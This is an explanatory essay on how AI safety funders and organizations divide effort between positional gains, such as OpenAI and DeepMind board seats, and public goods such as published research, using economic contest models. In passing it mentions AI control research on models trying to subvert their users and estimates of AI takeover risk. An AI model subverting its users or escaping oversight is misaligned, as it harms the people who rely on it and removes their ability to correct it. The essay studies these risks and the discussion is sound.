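# Positional and Public-Good Strategies in AI Safety

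## AI safety organizations and how they expect to make a difference

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The companies that build AI do some of this work. Charities, universities and government offices do much of the rest, and a few wealthy donors pay for a large part of it. Donors and organizations have to decide how much to spend on positions close to the people who build AI, and how much on knowledge and tools that anyone can use.

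Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded AI safety both by seeking influence at an AI laboratory and by paying for research. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research the grant would support. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes an earlier grant that funded research directly, providing $5,555,550 over five years to start an academic center for AI safety under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

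The board seat is a positional gain, an advantage whose value depends on holding it instead of, or ahead of, someone else. Seats are limited, and one is worth having because most people who care about the company's decisions do not have one. Economists model the pursuit of such prizes as a contest. A research center's papers are a public good, because one laboratory can use a published method without leaving less of it for the next, and the center cannot easily keep anyone from using it. An organization may need a position to produce a public good. For example, an outside tester needs access to a company's unreleased model, which few people have, before it can publish a report that everyone can read.

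### Two theories of change

Charities use the term "theory of change" for an organization's account of the steps by which its work is supposed to lead to the outcome it wants. The term is common in community development, where Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, a guide for the Aspen Institute, turned it into a planning method. Planners start with the long-term goal and work backwards to its preconditions, which must each be necessary and together be sufficient for the goal. Only then do they choose activities, decide how to measure success at each step, and write down the assumptions linking the steps.

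If every step is necessary, one failure breaks the chain. For a board seat, a short version of the chain runs as follows:

1. A funder obtains a seat on the board of an AI company.
2. The company faces a decision in which safety would cost it time or money.
3. The holder of the seat uses it to change that decision (the step most likely to fail).
4. The company releases a safer system than it would have done otherwise.

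For published research:

1. A funder pays researchers to look for ways of making AI systems safer.
2. The researchers find a method that works and publish it.
3. The companies that build the most capable systems adopt it (the step most likely to fail).
4. Those systems are safer than they would have been otherwise.

A position can easily go unused. The other directors may outvote its holder, or the holder may save up goodwill for a later dispute that never comes. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether this has happened, because they would need to know what the company would have done with someone else in the seat. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, credited Karnofsky with making room for safety and governance concerns, but added that influence of this kind is hard to establish on any board. Open Philanthropy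 had anticipated this difficulty, and one of the questions it set itself for later review was whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did.

Safety research may produce good methods that nobody uses. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues against putting more money into research for this reason. According to the post, most of the known best practices are basic ideas that were available from the start, and since companies under competitive pressure do not seem to adopt them, someone will have to enforce them. The post cites rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and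 a slowdown in development, his estimate falls to about 7%. These are one researcher's tentative guesses, and the gap between them reflects the extra time a slowdown would give as well as wider use of known methods. Still, a gap that large implies that much of the value of safety research depends on people other than the researchers.

A funder's measure of success can hide this weak step. For the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. The center could meet both conditions without any company using its work. But Open Philanthropy mainly wanted more researchers to learn about the subject and make careers in it, and adoption by companies was not the grant's immediate purpose.

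### Who does the work and who pays

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and related work. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate comes from web searches for organizations that work on AI safety and misses academics who do such work under another name. It also lists 10 people at the Berkeley center, while a researcher there counted about 18.

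Frontier AI companies, also called labs, build the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety teams test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and study how they work internally. The companies publish only some of this research. Investors and customers fund all of the work, so the safety teams don't need donations, but their employers have products to sell.

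Nonprofit and university groups produce papers, software and data, nearly all of it free to use. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to subvert its users. Epoch AI collects public data on computing power and model capabilities. Philanthropy usually funds this kind of work. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder supports both Redwood and Epoch. It also reports that Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving, for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

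Evaluators measure how capable and how dangerous models are. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes measurements so that governments, companies and the public can judge whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies, but it relies on the companies for large amounts of free access to models, which they could presumably withdraw.

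Some people who do this work doubt that publishing results is enough. In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, someone who built one of the tasks in METR's test suite writes that they are now less proud of having worked on evaluations of general capability. They ask those who run such tests to state whom each one should inform and what that audience will do with the results.

Policy groups propose laws and standards and advise officials. Much of their output never appears in public. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, the French group CeSIA describes 70% of its work as private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. Such a memo is hardly a public good, since only one person reads it, and it competes with other memos for that person's attention. Foundations fund much of this work. The Astralis Foundation, for example, supports the European team of the Institute for Law &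 AI.

Training programs are a form of field-building, which brings people and institutions into AI safety and leaves research and policy work to others. BlueDot Impact, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, began in 2022 by teaching newcomers about AI safety and now also gives them grants. A course can serve thousands of students, but each graduate can take only one full-time job. One respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programs for the labs. The respondent thought this was fine but wanted more effort spent on experienced people who could found organizations.

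Government institutes have public money and some official standing. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading systems before release, briefs policymakers and funds outside research. When recruiting, it says it has more than 100 technical staff and ["priority access to top models"](). The United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union has an AI Office.

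The remaining organizations are funders, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes about a dozen of them in detail. Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, while Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer and had not published a list of its grants in this area by November 2026. There are fewer independent sources of money than funders, since Moskovitz now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a newer platform, Lightcone Commons. Several of the larger funders find most of their grantees through their own research and take few or no open applications, so anyone seeking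 a grant may first have to get noticed.

### Why the choice is sharper in AI

A method for making frontier models safer protects nobody until one of a handful of companies builds it into a model. A charity that hands out bed nets, by contrast, can buy them without any influence over the manufacturer, and they work in any house where someone hangs them. Companies made more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), and the developers of several of the largest systems no longer disclose the training code, the size of the model or the amount of training data. Outside researchers often cannot check whether a published safety method would work on the systems that matter most.

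Computing power is also somewhat concentrated. The middle estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI. That is a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise points out that most of the world's AI computing power lies outside the frontier labs, but adds that their share may become much larger within a few years.

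*Let's have more partial insiders* (2026) lists the scarce things that employees of these companies have: access to the inner workings of unreleased models, training data, computing power, knowledge of what the company will build next, and the chance to argue with its leaders. The post's main point is that companies choose to bundle these things with employment. They could give some of them to outsiders, as they already do for METR and the AI Security Institute. Where companies agree to this, a researcher can have access and remain free to criticize them, but the companies still decide who gets access and on what terms.

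Short timelines add to the pressure. In February 2026, ahead of a meeting on existential risk, the survey that drew the remark about fellowships asked 59 of those due to attend when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent saw a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The respondents are not a neutral sample, since someone who expects such systems in the next century has little reason to make a career of AI safety, and one reader complained that the organizers had mostly invited people who already shared a set of views. Another reader pointed to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That survey asked about a stricter milestone and is three years old, a long time in this field. But the forecasts of safety organizations' own leaders matter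 most for how those organizations spend.

Someone who expects decisive events within a decade has a reason to prefer positions of influence. Training researchers and spreading results in a new field takes years, whereas a board director can vote at the next meeting. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly in 2017. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on reducing risk. It also found the more distant future too hard to predict to bet on any one line of research, so it preferred a close relationship with OpenAI, which might be useful in many situations.

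The same urgency has drawbacks. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued that people in AI safety tend to gather power more than most advocacy groups do, partly because of their sense of urgency. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that nobody gets anything done without gathering some power, and he did not call it wrong in itself. But outsiders cannot easily tell a well-meant bid for influence from a selfish one, so they resist both. Ngo also expected the struggle for control of AI to attract people who are extremely good at winning such struggles, which would make positions harder to get and keep.

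A short horizon can also be a reason to fund public goods. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and that money now is worth more to organizations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan. This was a reason to fund research and public information faster. Coefficient Giving increased its support for Redwood Research and Epoch AI and, 12 days after the first conversation about the idea, approved a first grant for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

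## How to tell a positional gain from a public good

Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board was clearly a positional gain, and a research paper anyone can read is a public good. Many other uses of money are harder to classify, such as a grant that pays for a seat on a committee that writes a free standard, or one that trains a researcher whom several groups will then try to hire. Economists have definitions of both kinds of good and a simple model of the resources people spend competing for a prize.

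### Rivalry and exclusion

In a 1954 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that everyone enjoys in common, so that one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). A year later he gave an outdoor circus and national defense as examples (reprinted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*). Economists now call these goods nonrival. A published method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests is nonrival, but a researcher's working hours are rival, because an hour spent on one project can't be spent on another.

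In 1959, Richard Musgrave added the separate criterion of whether people can be kept from using a good. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, even though one more viewer usually takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the open sea are the reverse case, because each catch leaves fewer for other boats but it is hard to keep those boats out. Textbooks usually call something a "public good" only if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else.

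| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude others | Private good: a researcher's working hours, a board seat | Club good: safety findings shared only among member companies |
| Hard to exclude others | Common resource: a regulator's attention, when anyone may send in comments | Public good: a published method, a free test of model behavior |

Club goods matter in AI because competitors may be willing to share safety findings only with each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the leading labs should coordinate on safety research, since competition could otherwise push them into a race to the bottom. If the findings stayed among those labs, a university group or a small developer could not build on them. Secrecy makes sense for some results, such as a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards, because they would also help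 attackers.

A good can move from one category to another. Radio was a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has since made it possible to exclude people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In AI safety, the owner often decides which category a good belongs to. A set of test questions is a club good while a company shares it with a few partners, and it comes close to a public good once the company puts it online. Even then it may not be perfectly nonrival, because developers can train their models on the questions, which makes the test less informative. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, calls the standard definition highly restrictive because it requires that extra users cost nothing. Few real products meet it, and free software falls slightly short if someone has to maintain it and answer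 questions.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of scientists who met in Venice called AI safety as a whole a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether that framework is useful. The framework describes the outcome well, because everyone escapes the disaster if nobody loses control of a powerful AI system. Organizations that seek board seats want this outcome just as much as those that publish research, so the way to tell the two strategies apart is to look at what an organization uses and produces in pursuing it.

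### Goods whose value depends on rank

A board seat and a laptop are in the same box of the table because both are rival and their owners can keep others from using them. However, when a charity buys a laptop, the factory can make another. A board cannot meet demand for seats this way, because each seat it adds makes every vote count for less.

Fred Hirsch named this difference in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His "positional economy" covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that get worse as more people use them. Economic growth cannot supply enough of them. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* gives the example of a company's presidency, which not everyone can hold.

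Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, sets aside things that are merely fixed in amount, such as land, and concentrates on those that depend on relative standing, such as power and status. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts that different people consume, and X is the total supply, the three kinds of good look like this:

- Private good: x₁ + x₂ + … = X. People divide the supply among them.
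- Public good: x₁ = x₂ = … = X. Everyone has all of it.
- Positional good: x₁ + x₂ + … = 0. One person's superiority is someone else's inferiority.

A positional good can be expensive even though the gains and losses from it add up to zero. Vatiero's example is San Gimignano, a medieval town in Tuscany where rich families built about eighty towers to display their power. They left a gap the width of a brick between neighboring towers, although sharing a wall would have been cheaper. Vatiero thinks the extra cost was deliberate and kept out families who could not afford a whole tower.

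In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the economist Robert Frank argues that some goods are more positional than others. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of vacation where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most say they would take the four weeks. Housing is therefore more positional than vacation time. Frank compares spending on positional goods to an arms race, in which two countries keep buying weapons, neither becomes safer, and both have less to spend at home.

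One way to tell a positional gain from a public good in safety work is to imagine that every organization got the same increase at once. If every group published twice as many sound results, everyone would know more. But if every group doubled its meetings with the same official, each would have the same share of the official's attention as before, and the official would have less time for anything else.

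Some economists doubt that positional spending wastes as much as Frank believes. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, agrees that the scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. Safety groups on good terms can reduce the waste by agreeing in advance which of them will seek a given post.

### What it costs to compete

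Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the economic theory of contests, which grew largely out of Gordon Tullock's work in 1967 and 1980. A contest has a set of contestants, a prize, and a rule that turns the contestants' efforts into chances of winning. In the simplest version of Tullock's rule, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Suppose that two groups, A and B, each value a prize at 100. If A spends x and B spends y, A wins with probability x/(x + y), and A's expected gain is

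100x/(x + y) − x.

Spending one more unit raises the expected value of A's prize by 100y/(x + y)². A should keep spending until this gain falls to 1. B faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives 100/(4x) = 1, so x = 25.

Each group pays 25 for an even chance at a prize worth 100, so it gains 25 on average. Together, the two groups spend half the value of the prize. A coin toss would have given them the same odds at no cost. If both doubled their budgets to 50, the odds would still be even, but the expected gain would fall to zero.

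The groups would do better if they agreed to spend only 5 each, leaving each 45 ahead on average. But then A could break the agreement, spend about 17, win more than three times in four, and expect to come out about 60 ahead. B has the same temptation. The waste grows with more contestants. If n equal contestants compete, they spend 100(n − 1)/n in total, or 75 for four and 90 for ten, so each of the ten can expect to come out only 1 ahead.

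Competing can still be worthwhile for a contestant that values the prize much more than its rival does. If A values the prize at 300 and B at 100, A spends about 56, B spends about 19, and A wins three times in four. A's expected gain is about 169, compared with 150 from a coin toss. Corchón shows that, in this two-sided model, a contestant prefers the contest to a coin toss if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does.

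The model also assumes that the effort produces nothing except a chance of winning. Some efforts produce more, and Corchón notes that a planner who would stop a fight over monopoly rights might well subsidize a contest in research and development. A competition for a research prize may produce ten good papers, nine of them by the losers, while lobbying an official over dinner produces much less of value.

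By contrast, a free safety test might cost 30 to build and be worth 8 to each of ten users. The users would gain 80 in total, so it is well worth building, but any user who paid for it alone would lose 22. If all ten split the cost equally, each would pay 3 and come out 5 ahead, yet each would do better still if the others paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar free-rider problem among frontier AI companies. A serious accident at one company could make the public lose trust in the whole industry, so each company benefits when the others are careful, whether or not it is careful itself.

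A donor who cares about all ten users can pay the 30. The 50 that A and B spent on their contest would cover this, with 20 left over. These numbers are made up, and a seat at a real AI company could be worth far more than a test. But the seat's value to safety depends heavily on who would have held it otherwise.

### Who would have won instead

Suppose a safety group and a lobbyist who opposes all regulation of AI are competing for a place on a government panel. The place would be worth 100 to safety if the group won it and nothing if the lobbyist did. If the group stays out, safety gets nothing. If both spend 25, the group has an even chance of winning, so the average benefit is 50, or 25 after subtracting the group's spending. In elections too, each side's spending often partly cancels the other's.

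If the rival is another safety group, the same victory is worth much less. Suppose one group would do work worth 100 on the panel and the other work worth 90. A win for the better group adds only 10, because the other 90 displaces work the panel would have had anyway. If each group treats the place as worth about 100, they will spend about 50 between them competing over a difference of 10.

Two groups that agreed on these figures would have no reason to compete. But each may think it would do the better job, or may want the prestige and grants that come with the place. Some of the disagreement may be real, since groups that both care about safety can want opposite things from a panel. In that case, winning the place matters more than it would if the winner had displaced a group with the same aims.

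Allies share the benefits of defeating a real opponent. Vatiero makes the same point about national security, which is a public good for the citizens of one country and can be a positional good against a rival country. A law requiring safety tests would benefit every group that wanted it, including those that spent nothing on the campaign. Corchón analyzes this kind of contest between groups and finds that each member tends to leave the effort to the others. If everyone values the law equally and each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last, the larger side makes more effort in total but less per member. Safety groups may therefore put too much effort into competing with each other and too little into competing with their shared opponents.

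### How contributions combine

Public goods also differ in how separate contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed a simple sum, and described two other rules. The amount everyone gets is set by the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and by the largest under a best-shot rule. If three companies contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the result is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* divides global public goods the same way, into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts.

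The sum rule fits work such as collecting reports of AI accidents, where every report adds a little. Finding a safety method is closer to the best-shot rule. Once one team has a good way to catch sabotage in model-written code, others can copy it, and a worse method adds little. There is still a case for funding several teams, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed.

Caution among developers is closer to weakest-link, since a single careless company may undo everyone else's care. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, another developer could still release dangerous ones. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), danger begins when the most capable system outpaces what safety research and institutions can handle, and a disaster permanently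 ends the profits of both companies. One company can slow down and still face this danger if its rival does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which one party becomes more likely to do something harmful by mistake as more well-meaning parties act separately on imperfect knowledge.

In theory, a weakest-link good should suffer least from free riding, because anyone who holds back lowers the supply for everyone, themselves included. A best-shot good should suffer most, since one contributor is enough. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments where people contributed in sequence. AI companies may behave worse than the people in these experiments. A careless company saves what it would have spent on caution and may also take customers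 from its more careful rivals, who may not be able to see how careful it has been.

Cornes (2007) extends the theory to "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, which lie between the pure rules and the simple sum. Caution about AI is probably a weaker-link good. A hobbyist with an old model can undo only a little of what the careful companies achieve, while a careless company with the most capable model could undo most of it.

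Whether a public good is best-shot or weakest-link affects what a funder should pay for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the methods were available but some developers had not adopted them. A funder can support a new method by paying a few strong teams to develop and publish it. Getting the least careful developer to use it may take a law, or someone with influence inside that company. A board seat at the most careful company does little for a weakest-link good unless other companies follow its example.

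### Cases that fit neither label

A seat on a standards committee is positional if the committee has few places or can listen to only a few people. The standard the committee writes is nonrival. It is also a public good if anyone can read and use it for free, but some standards bodies charge for copies. A member's contribution is the difference between the standard the committee adopts and the one it would have adopted with someone else in the seat.

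Early access to an unreleased model is harder to classify. It is a club good while the company has computing power to spare, because one tester's use barely reduces what is left for others and the company can refuse anyone it likes. It becomes a positional gain if the company admits only two or three testers, or if access is valuable because it lets people learn something before others do. If every competent tester got access at once, the public would have more test results to read, but an investor who had hoped to trade on early news would lose the advantage.

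A newly trained researcher's labor is a private good, but training adds to the supply of that labor. Hirsch considered education partly positional, because employers ask for degrees once enough people have them. *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a critical discussion of the book, criticizes this definition of positional goods as far too broad. In AI safety, whether training is positional depends on whether the number of jobs is fixed. If funders create jobs when good candidates appear, an extra graduate adds to the work done on safety. If they fund the same number of jobs regardless, the graduate mostly adds to the competition for them, though employers may end up with slightly better staff. In either case, hiring a researcher away from another safety group largely moves work between groups.

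An evaluator's reputation for independence is mainly an input to a public good, with a smaller positional part. If every evaluator refused money from AI companies, readers would have more reason to trust all of their reports, so most of the benefit would remain. An evaluator would lose only the advantage in competing for grants and attention that it gets from refusing company money when others accept it.

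Some people take a position in order to publish from it. A researcher at a frontier company, for example, may use data that outsiders cannot see to write a publicly available paper. The job is positional, and the paper is a public good, though only once it is published. To judge what the arrangement achieves, one would subtract what the next candidate for the job would have published, and check whether the company lets its staff publish results that embarrass it.

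The label therefore belongs to the inputs and outputs of an activity, and each may need a different one. It rarely fits a whole organization, and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, does work of both kinds. The later estimate of how AI safety money divides uses the following rule:

1. Label each grant or project separately, according to the purpose that the funder or recipient states.
2. Label the input positional if the work depends on something only a few can hold, such as a seat, restricted access or an official's time. Otherwise label it ordinary. Salaries are ordinary unless the stated purpose is to win a particular person from another employer.
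3. Label the output public if anyone can use it free of charge and without permission, club if only members or chosen recipients can use it, and positional if it is itself an advantage over others, such as a board seat, an election victory or private influence over an official.
4. Give training and other field-building a separate output label, because the people it brings in go on to both kinds of work.
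5. Add up the money by output, and record any positional input beside it.
6. If a grant pays for several kinds of output and no source gives the split, count the whole amount as mixed.

Under this rule, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI counts as positional because the grant's main purpose was the partnership, even though OpenAI published research at the time. A grant for tests on an unreleased model counts as public if the tester publishes the results, but the classification includes a note that the work needed a positional input.

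## Board seats and other formal control over AI companies

Directors, unlike advisers, can vote to dismiss a company's chief executive. People worried about AI have therefore sought formal rights over the companies that build it, such as board seats, conditions attached to a sale, and trusts or charities with the power to appoint directors. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all granted such rights. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss the chief executive, but he was reinstated.

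### DeepMind's ethics board

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. He invested in AI companies because he considered the technology a threat. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). This reasoning works if the company would have raised the money anyway, because a worried investor then replaces an indifferent one. If the company would not have raised it otherwise, the investment also speeds up the company's work.

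Tallinn's stake in DeepMind gave him few votes. He wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board. Tallinn told The Guardian in 2017 that, as far as he knew, DeepMind chose Google's offer, although it was not the best financially, partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work. He did not know the details of the negotiations.

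Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the board's members or describe what they discussed. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2016 that the board had met and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members about the issues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy, telling The Guardian that a body concerned with long-term questions should take the time to do the job well. But DeepMind was evidently able to run an open board when it wanted one. By then it had set up a second board, for its health projects, with named, unpaid members who were free to speak publicly and were to issue an annual statement.

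DeepMind's managers also asked Google for more independence, proposing a partial spinout or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. This was not the neutral board Tallinn had described. Before the sale, DeepMind could have gone to another buyer if Google refused its terms. Afterwards, the managers had little to bargain with because Google owned DeepMind and paid for its losses.

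By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. He complained that leaders of AI companies worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. Anthropic and other companies he had funded had not signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Anthropic replied that it never signs petitions.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave it a board seat at an organization that was building the technology. The grant was $30 million, paid at $10 million a year, and carried no equity. Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

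The funder was looking for organizations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It hoped that if a leading laboratory took safety seriously, the subject would gain legitimacy and researchers elsewhere would find it easier to build careers in it. It also hoped to learn more about AI research and meet the people doing it.

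Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It cited the influence it expected OpenAI to have if transformative AI came soon, and its own willingness to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It normally avoided supplying too much of any group's budget, because a group that depends on one funder answers mainly to that funder, but OpenAI had other donors and could take a large grant without this problem. These are reasons to think a close relationship with OpenAI was worth $30 million, but they don't explain why it had to cost that much. Open Philanthropy said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking.

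Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. The first question was easy to satisfy, since Open Philanthropy could answer yes even if only its own views had changed.

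Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and counted existing informal relationships as an advantage, because they would help the two organizations communicate. Those relationships also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially. The Amodeis later left to help found Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest.

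### What the seat cost

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) disputed the view that $30 million was a low price for a seat on the board of an organization with a billion dollars behind it. He argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the public support of Open Philanthropy, the most important funder in AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

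Several readers objected. One asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and could hire whomever it liked. This reader suggested that OpenAI might have offered the seat because it valued Karnofsky's advice, and charged for it so that it could turn away other organizations. Another pointed out that donors had only pledged a billion dollars, so $30 million could have mattered a good deal in the short run. A third broadly accepted Hoffman's account but was unsure whether the endorsement did harm.

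Hoffman answered that people deciding a year later where to put their effort would see that the field's main funder supported OpenAI and that the other safety groups it funded had not objected, and would take this for a consensus. If the money did matter to OpenAI, he thought the grant was still a mistake, because it would help OpenAI grow and he believed OpenAI's work increased the danger.

The money probably did matter to OpenAI. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of that year's expenses, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of its costs. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million in total. This weakens Hoffman's inference, which assumed the payment was a token one, but strengthens his worry about helping OpenAI grow.

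How much the grant strengthened OpenAI depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Someone who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that there was effectively no chance OpenAI would have failed to start. They thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. The other founding donors might also have given more. On this account, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's turn toward commercial investors. Another participant replied that AI research is unpredictable, and that more money pays for more attempts at an impressive result. OpenAI would surely have existed without the grant, but it might have been less successful.

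The same author recalled that OpenAI's attitude was more like a friendly invitation than a sale. This supports the part of Hoffman's argument that says OpenAI wanted the relationship for more than the cash, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted the endorsement or the advice. A defender of the grant later said its main possible downside was implicit endorsement, which may have encouraged people from the effective altruism movement to work at OpenAI. He still thought the influence had been worth it, partly because OpenAI had put more emphasis on alignment.

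### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had legal control of the company, had six directors. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee. On November 17 Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

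Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft for betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 and produced sworn accounts from most of the people involved. Several of them had interests of their own. Musk owned a rival AI company, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

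Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The directors who cared most about oversight gained their majority through a series of departures for unrelated reasons, without winning any new seats.

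The directors also found it difficult to learn what was happening in the company. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Two years before the trial, she had told a podcast that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation when directors raised a concern (Fortune (2024)). McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders to keep directors informed, and that the board had come to doubt what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

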